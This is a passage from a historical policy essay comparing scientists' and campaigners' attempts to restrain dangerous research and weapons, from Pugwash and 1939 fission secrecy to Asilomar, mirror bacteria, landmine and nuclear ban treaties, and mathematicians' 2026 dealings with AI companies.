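The partial test ban had other origins. President Eisenhower had proposed one in 1959. Sakharov, then still a Soviet weapons designer, wrote in his memoirs that he had urged the idea on his minister in 1962, so the most direct Soviet scientific advice may have come through the weapons ministry. Public alarm about fallout and the Cuban missile crisis also pushed Kennedy and Khrushchev towards an agreement.

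In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee raised a different objection, portraying the conferences as a tool of Soviet propaganda. It exaggerated, but it had noticed a real imbalance. The Soviet authorities chose who could attend from their side, while most American participants decided for themselves. Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists more credit in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), arguing that contacts like these gave reform-minded Soviet officials arguments they could use at home. His argument seems plausible for the test ban and stronger for missile defence, where American scientists spent years persuading Soviet colleagues that defensive systems would speed up the arms race, before the two governments limited such systems in 1972.

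Pugwash probably made an agreement easier to reach but did not cause it. It had no rules to enforce or penalties to impose.

### Chinese and Western AI scientists

The closest current equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Four scientists started them in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the 2024 Venice statement the most substantive consensus of the first three meetings.

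The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants warned that within a year people with little technical skill would have access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states had previously held. They asked states to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and work together to prevent them. They also called for stronger safeguards on frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

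Like Pugwash, the dialogues bring together respected scientists from rival powers, and they depend on Beijing's tolerance as Pugwash depended on Moscow's. But the Pugwash scientists brought a device that negotiators could argue over, whereas the London statement mostly lists priorities. Pugwash could also concentrate on governments, because governments owned the bombs. Companies build frontier AI, so a minister who agrees with the scientists still has to make those companies comply.

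There is some sign of influence in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere, to a small group of Chinese scientists who grew concerned in the late 2010s. Some of them had taken part in the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and in international statements on AI risk. But domestic priorities also shaped the association, and the Chinese government, which wants AI for its own reasons, had several motives for setting it up.

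### Mathematicians and the AI companies

In 2026 mathematicians tried to govern AI through credit and norms, the tools that scientific unions have always had. They had good reason to try, because AI systems were solving famous open problems and the companies that owned the systems were announcing the results themselves.

The first attempt began in September 2025, when about 60 people from ten countries met in Leiden. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months on a text. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June, asks mathematicians to disclose any AI they use, take responsibility for correctness themselves, trace and credit earlier work, and give credit only to humans. It also asks journals and societies to refuse to treat a press release as publication, and funders to weigh these values when they pay for joint projects with industry.

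Sorger (2026), in *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, told the union's national members of its support the same day. That support matters because the IMU is the only body that represents mathematicians from all countries, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. The declaration later passed 4,400 signatories. The working group admitted that mathematicians have no role in corporate decisions comparable to their standing in universities and public policy.

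The second attempt took about a week. In early September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On 11 September Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that companies were using those problems as a benchmark, when a solution is only a proxy for understanding. They feared that many rushed answers would leave earlier authors without credit and students without the problems they learn from. Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had.

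More than 7,000 people signed within a week, but not all mathematicians agreed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who argued that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that groups of people can learn to interpret a machine's proof as they do a very long human one. Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, published his reasons for not signing. Jacob Tsimerman had already announced, when he won the medal in July, that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

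OpenAI had already hosted leading mathematicians in early August, when Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Soon after the September declaration, it approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members include Gowers, Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration, and Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president of the IMU. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that members had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

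The group's first job was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large batch of new results. It asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, gives advice on how to release such results, but it opens with a request that AI laboratories stop testing advanced problems on models that outside scientists cannot use.

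OpenAI followed much of the group's advice but declined its request to stop evaluating internal models on mathematics. On 6 October it published 722 papers, in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems it had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it had drawn on the group's recommendations. It set up procedures for revising papers and correcting citations, supplied many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and promised to pay for workshops on understanding the results. It also said it was important to continue the evaluations.

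Within a month, and without help from any government, OpenAI changed how it releases results, though the company still decided whether to produce them. The mathematicians had set a rule, but they had no way to penalize a firm that can publish on its own website and get headlines the same day.

Their hold on individual mathematicians is firmer, though informal. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) describes monitoring by one person, Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent. He opened every new paper in two fields over five days in September to see whether it carried a statement on AI use, and set out to write politely to some of the authors.

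Two developments weaken the mathematicians' position. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes trust moving from human referees to the Lean checker, and referees who withhold their judgment have less influence once a computer can certify the proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that anyone with access to a capable model can now try to solve famous problems, so such work will continue no matter who disapproves.

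Companies still need people who understand a result and can teach it, which a proof checker cannot yet provide. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (26 October) calls its new manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company has asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to make sense of them. Mathematicians could refuse that work. OpenAI would then lose some prestige and its results would spread more slowly, but it could still train its next model.

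## When researchers agreed to hold back dangerous work

The mathematicians who objected to OpenAI's methods were trying to restrain other people's research. Researchers have more power over their own work, because they can decline to run an experiment or withhold its result. Physicists tried this in 1939 and molecular biologists in 1974, and synthetic biologists have been trying since 2024. Whether such an agreement holds depends on who has to join it, who would gain by breaking it, and what they would lose.

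### The fission papers of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that if an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, the process could multiply into a chain reaction of enormous power. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the participants' papers and interviews, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

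In January 1939 news reached New York that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, saying he might cable later to propose holding back publication. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

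The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority, and Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller outvoted him. The *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, held their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers.

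Only the French had not joined, and on 7 April Joliot-Curie cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The French also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth blamed the refusal on a letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined. Weart points instead to a mistaken press report that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery.

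His team's next paper appeared on 22 April and estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about uranium. The plan had needed only a few laboratories to agree, but one refusal was enough to end it. Laboratories had an incentive to refuse, since refusing carried no penalty and whoever published first got the credit.

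### Censorship that worked, for one side

Szilard kept pressing for secrecy after the war began. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The American government's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy. At its April 1940 meeting, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

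Then, on 15 June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, without noticing what it meant for fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee would circulate sensitive papers privately and publish them later with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation.

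Breit's plan, like Szilard's, was meant to protect scientists' credit, but it was easier to enforce. A physicist who wanted to break the rule needed an editor to print the paper, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. Breit also held a post at the National Research Council, and France was falling to the German army as he wrote. Even so, according to NIST's *World War II Research*, control of the journals took effect almost a year after the first appeals.

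The best evidence that secrecy mattered concerns carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide the result, but the head of the Columbia group persuaded him to do it. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and chose heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

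That is probably too strong. Mark Walker, a historian of the German programme, has argued that army officials learned that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and preferred heavy water partly because pure enough carbon would cost too much. In 1942 the army also concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late for the war. The secret may have slowed German scientists' work on a reactor, but they were a long way from a bomb for other reasons. Withholding papers also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

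The physicists had agreed to keep their results secret but not to stop their research. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* recounts that in the summer of 1939 Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support an American effort. The censorship slowed rivals while Szilard's own side continued its work.

By 1945 the scientists had lost control of the project. According to the CERN Courier, work at the University of Chicago's laboratory was less hectic than at Los Alamos, and some scientists there tried to warn policymakers that nobody could keep the science secret for long. On 11 June a committee under the physicist James Franck finished a report that predicted an arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. Five days later four scientific advisers,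 Fermi among them, told the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed surrender terms and refused them. They sent it through official channels, where General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August. Truman probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The signatories could have refused to work, as Joseph Rotblat, who later organised the Pugwash conferences, had done the year before. But the main designs were finished, so a refusal in Chicago that July would hardly have delayed the bomb.

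### Recombinant DNA and the funders' penalty

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he dropped the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that inserted genes from animal viruses. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to write guidelines. It had no legal force, but no one is known to have broken the halt. Few laboratories had the technique, their leaders knew one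 another, and the halt was to last only until a conference the following February.

About 150 people came to that conference at Asilomar, California, including scientists from more than a dozen countries, some lawyers, and journalists. The participants replaced the halt with rules that matched precautions to danger. They set out four levels of containment:

- Minimal: ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory.
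- Low: restricted access and more care to avoid releasing droplets.
- Moderate: gloves, safety cabinets, and air pressure kept lower inside than outside.
- High: isolated rooms with airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air.

For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous germs. Several later recalled that a session on their legal liability for accidents had helped them agree.

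The NIH issued guidelines based on these ideas in June 1976, and ORF Middle East credits Asilomar with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide. The NIH made accepting the guidelines a condition of funding. This condition supplied the third of the four powers, a way to penalize breaches. A university that ignored the rules risked its grants, so it had a reason to watch its own staff. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval.

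Private companies did not need the grants, so the guidelines did not bind them, but most said they would comply anyway. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor challenged Harvard's plans for a new laboratory. The city council halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and asked a board of ordinary residents to study them. In 1977 it passed an ordinance that covered companies too.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. Relaxing them was sensible, but it means the rules never had to hold for long against people with much to gain by breaking them. The Asilomar organisers also left weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a programme to apply genetic engineering to germ weapons, which it had just promised by treaty not to develop. The NIH enforced its guidelines as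 conditions on grants, so they could not restrain the Soviet programme.

### The gene-edited babies

The halt on heritable human genome editing depended almost entirely on disapproval. CRISPR, a technique from 2012, made it cheap to change chosen genes, and a change to an embryo passes to that person's descendants. In October 2015 a UNESCO committee called for a halt to such editing (Genetic Literacy Project, *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing*, 2015). That December the organisers of an international summit, whose hosts included the Chinese, British and American academies, said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed.

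In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Doctors already had safe ways to stop fathers with HIV from infecting their children. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried little penalty. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had objected privately, but none stopped him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

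He Jiankui needed published methods, a small team and the cooperation of a fertility clinic. Thousands of laboratories had those methods, so the halt on heritable genome editing relied on the restraint of far more people than Berg's halt had. The Chinese government punished He afterwards, but that could not undo the births. Berg and 17 others no longer thought that scientists' disapproval was enough. In March 2019 their *Nature* article, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, asked countries to commit to not allowing clinical use for a fixed period.

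### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise their targets partly by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

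Concern about mirror life grew partly out of philanthropic funding. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that in 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological threats, including mirror life. That same year, the US National Science Foundation was funding a team to build mirror cells. Five years later, some of that team joined Esvelt in warning against them, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

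In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), 38 scientists argued that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that no safeguard would be reliable enough. They asked regulators not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They did not oppose research on single mirror molecules, because these may make long-lasting drugs.

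This halt has advantages that the genome-editing one lacked. The work is expensive and has many difficult steps, and the scientists who called for the halt see little benefit that chemists could not get in other ways. The people best placed to do the work were among those giving it up. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND scientist argues that someone trying to cause a catastrophe could not do the basic research alone, so legitimate laboratories can stop them by not doing it first. In the same discussion, a Minnesota biologist who had worked on mirror cells admits that she saw the danger only when others showed her the evidence, and warns against relying on such luck.

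By late 2026 the halt had wide support but little binding force. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders had ruled out paying for mirror organisms, and that participants at a 2025 conference at Asilomar signed a statement against creating them unless future research shows them to be safe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity specialist, was disappointed that the main scientific bodies had not adopted one.

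Chinese scientists have taken part from the start, unlike the French in Szilard's campaign. Chenli Liu, who co-wrote the 2024 warning and leads a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, is one of four chairs of the Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, published a joint statement with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association reaffirming that mirror organisms "should never be created".

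The most prominent dissenter, Ting Zhu of Westlake University, also works in China. He builds mirror molecules, and accepts that nobody should make dangerous organisms but opposes early limits on the research leading up to them. Zhu (2025) writes that his group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 units, and has worked since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins. He proposes waiting to set limits until somebody assembles an ordinary living cell from its parts, which he argues would still leave time to regulate mirror cells. He also thinks that some mirror molecules might provoke a stronger immune response than the warning assumed. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, while the evidence on immunity is less certain. Laboratory tests could help settle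 this without making anything dangerous.

The two sides disagree about whether there will be a clear warning in time. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, say there are few reliable early signs, and that it might already be too late for containment once the first experiment succeeds. They reject secrecy as unworkable and likely to make rivals suspicious, and want the United States to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects others are trying. Zhu's checkpoint would be visible if academic scientists reached it, but much less so if a secret programme did. The hardest case for both sides is the mirror ribosome, which would speed up drug research but bring a mirror cell closer.

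Nobody is close to making a mirror bacterium, so researchers have not yet had to give up something within reach. Their restraint will be tested when the remaining steps take little money or effort.

### Where AI research differs

AI research resembles the successful cases in that only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems. An agreement is more likely to hold among fewer groups. If each group independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, all five groups in a small field would keep it about 77 per cent of the time, but all 50 in a larger field would keep it only about 8 per cent of the time. The leading AI researchers also know one another, as Berg's colleagues did.

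But AI researchers do not decide what their companies build. Berg could drop his own experiment, but if an engineer at an AI company drops one, a colleague will probably take it over. A lasting halt would need the agreement of the company's directors, who answer to investors and stand to lose far more than Joliot-Curie did. Mirror bacteria are easy to give up because they are not much use, whereas the abilities that make an AI system dangerous often make it valuable too. There is also no equivalent of the NIH, because AI companies pay for their own research.

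AI developers have also tried withholding results, and it went much as it had in 1939. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. Two graduate students released a copy of similar size that August, and OpenAI released the full version in November. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, mainly from competitors. That may slow others down, but like the physicists' censorship, it doesn't slow the companies keeping the secrets. Older methods are already published, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

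Automation further weakens scientists' ability to stop research by refusing to do it. A halt works because the research needs their labor and judgment, and because colleagues may notice a breach. When AI systems run the experiments, a company can continue with fewer people, leaving fewer to object to the work or report it.

A narrower agreement has better prospects, especially on work with little commercial value. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of many species, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data to make it less useful for designing them. They gave up very little. But they also released the model's weights, and other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it on the excluded viruses.

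## Campaigns that draft a treaty and get states to sign it

Biologists can hold back mirror bacteria because nobody else could make them. But militaries already have landmines and nuclear warheads, and only governments can give those up. In the 1990s campaigners found a way to get many governments to give up a weapon by treaty, without waiting for the ones that refused. They used it first against anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them.

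### How the landmine campaign worked

Six charities founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, with Jody Williams, an American activist, as coordinator. Some of the charities cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs, so they could tell governments that most victims were civilians and that many had been hurt years after the fighting stopped.

Defence ministries replied that armies needed mines. In 1996 the ICRC, which had called for a ban two years earlier, published a study of 26 conflicts by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier. He found that mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome, and dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed his conclusion. The study probably helped the campaign more than further hospital photographs would have, because sympathetic ministers could use it to answer their generals.

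The photographs were meant to make governments ashamed to own mines. Campaigners in Paris built a pyramid of shoes to represent people who had lost legs, and in January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola.

Meanwhile the official talks were failing. Governments were discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban. Their review ended in May 1996 with new limits on how armies could use mines, but no ban. That October Canada held its own meeting in Ottawa, where only governments that endorsed the aim of a ban could take full part. On the last day Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a treaty by the end of 1997.

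Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty. A core group of mostly small and middle-sized countries, including Norway, South Africa and Mexico, revised it over the next year with campaigners in the room. Other campaigners lobbied their own hesitant governments, sometimes through allies abroad. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked to keep its mines in Korea, to delay some obligations for nine years, and to be able to withdraw if its vital interests were at stake. The other delegates refused, and President Clinton did not sign. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. By then the campaign and Williams had won the Nobel Peace Prize.

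The United States, Russia and China would have accepted a text only if it allowed most of what they were already doing. The Oslo text, negotiated without requiring consensus, banned the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines, but it bound none of the three. The campaigners hoped that once enough countries had signed, the rest would be embarrassed into complying without signing.

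The treaty requires members to report every year on their stocks and minefields, but provides no permanent inspectors. The campaigners took on much of the monitoring. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes a network of organisations active in more than 100 countries. Since 1999 the network's researchers have published an annual report on which states keep the rules. It names members that break them as well as states outside the treaty. Greece, for example, should have destroyed its stock by March 2008 and still has some.

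### What the ban achieved

By late 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty bound 166 countries, and 94 of them had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. The Monitor now lists 12, and reports that probably only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are actively producing or developing them.

The effect on the 31 countries outside the treaty is harder to judge. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, the Monitor found only four of their governments using mines: Russia and Myanmar on a large scale, and Iran and North Korea along their borders. Some of the others didn't use mines simply because they were at peace. The United States is better evidence of an effect, because it fought several wars after 1991 and hardly used mines, although it was legally free to. But in late 2024 it announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine,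 after more than thirty years without exports.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about twice as many as in 2013. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of them were civilians. Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty, accounted for half of the total. Armed groups, which have not signed the treaty, also lay homemade mines in ten member countries. Of the 32 members that still had deadlines for clearing old minefields in 2025, 26 had been clearing them for twenty years or more.

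### The countries that left

No member had withdrawn from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, until December 2025. In March of that year the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland later joined them, according to Ukrinform's *Lithuania officially withdraws from Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines*. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a government notifies the United Nations. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

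All five countries gave the same reason for withdrawing. Finland's Foreign Ministry cites the country's defence needs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and adds that Finland still supports the treaty's humanitarian aims (*Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*). But the government plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028, according to Zaghloul's *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (2026). Lithuania's defence ministry said it would open talks on buying or making mines as soon as it was free to, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

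The campaigners' replies were fairly gentle. MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, acknowledged that Russia's neighbours had legitimate fears, and asked the three Baltic states to keep observing the treaty's norms after leaving it. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, pointed out that five states had renounced their obligations within months, but that clearing the mines they might lay could take decades. Human Rights Watch (2025) called on the remaining members to take strong action. In October 2026 campaigners were still trying to stop Finland and Poland from buying mines, and sent a letter to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers (Perttula, 2026, *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*).

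As in August 1914, members that feared for their own territory put national defence ahead of a shared pledge. This time, however, most of the other members kept the pledge, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

The war in Ukraine had also weakened Blagden's argument. Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's offensive of 2023, and many officers concluded that anti-personnel mines were still useful. Campaigners could fairly answer that much of the effect came from anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, but this did not persuade parliaments in countries near Russia.

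One clause in the treaty may have hurried the departures. A member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop governments from dropping the rule when it mattered most, so a government that expects a war has to leave before the war starts. Ukraine, already at war, told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. The remaining members have protested, but they cannot impose a penalty.

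Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands have recently joined, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The total is now 162, but the new members do not make up for the withdrawals. The Marshall Islands has no army, while Finland, which has left, shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia.

### A nuclear ban without nuclear powers

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in Melbourne in 2007 and modeled itself closely on the landmine campaign. Between March 2013 and December 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. Doctors and relief agencies, including the ICRC, testified that nobody could cope with the aftermath of even one bomb on a city. The usual forum for nuclear talks, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus and had produced no treaty since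 1996. The states that supported the campaign therefore went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In July 2017 delegates adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, and ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

The treaty bans developing, testing, making, owning, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force on 22 January 2021. Since September 2025, a majority of the world's states have signed or joined it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). By the end of November 2026 it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories.

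None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), and none has joined it. The countries that rely on American protection have stayed out too. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts Japan and South Korea among the treaty's opponents, alongside China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The NATO members Germany, Norway and Belgium sent observers to the parties' first two meetings but not to the third, in March 2025.

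The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, under Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, which built and later dismantled nuclear weapons. *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026) and called on every other country to join the treaty.

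Supporters of nuclear deterrence did not attend the conference, and consensus is easy among governments that have no warheads. The conference's most useful result will probably be the aid for victims. The president of the General Assembly told delegates that more than 12,000 warheads remained and that he expected the number to grow, according to allAfrica (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals had expired in February. The parties to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include five nuclear powers, had just failed to reach agreement at a third consecutive review conference. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, adds that nuclear-armed states had increased spending on their arsenals.

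ICAN's supporters argue that it is too early to judge, since stigma works slowly and many mine producers also stayed out at first. They can also cite ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, which decided in 2018 to sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons and gave the new treaty as one reason. Such sales do penalize these companies, but only slightly, because their main customer is a government.

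The comparison with mines makes the nuclear campaign look stronger than it is, though. Campaigners did best against mines, the weapon that powerful states valued least. Blagden could argue that armies would hardly miss them, but nuclear-armed governments think their warheads deter attack, and no study of past conflicts is likely to change their minds. Landmines are more like the machine gun, which Ding and Dafoe describe as essential to infantry but not strategic, than like nuclear weapons.

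### Weapons that pick their own targets

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, before most armies had autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They had an encouraging precedent in the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, which governments adopted after several years of expert meetings organised by the ICRC and before any army had used the lasers widely. Even the consensus rule did not block the ban, because no major power much wanted the weapon.

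The ICRC has gone further on autonomous weapons than it usually does. In May 2021 it recommended banning those that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It also recommended restricting the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate and what they may attack. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly urged governments to agree on a treaty by 2026. The ICRC loses little access by publishing advice on future law, since it is not accusing anyone.

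The talks have stayed mostly in Geneva, under the same consensus-bound convention that failed to ban mines. They began in 2014. Russia has opposed a binding treaty throughout, and for years the United States preferred voluntary guidelines. Campaigners therefore turned to the General Assembly as well:

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 |
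| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 |

These majorities are as large as any the landmine campaign had, but the resolutions asked for little. The first requested a report from the secretary-general, and the second set up two days of consultations in New York. The United States, which had previously voted yes, joined Russia in voting against the third.

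Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva again in the late summer of 2026 (Fruet, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, 2026). Their mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. Even if they had fully succeeded, they would still have had to negotiate the treaty that Guterres and Spoljaric wanted by 2026.

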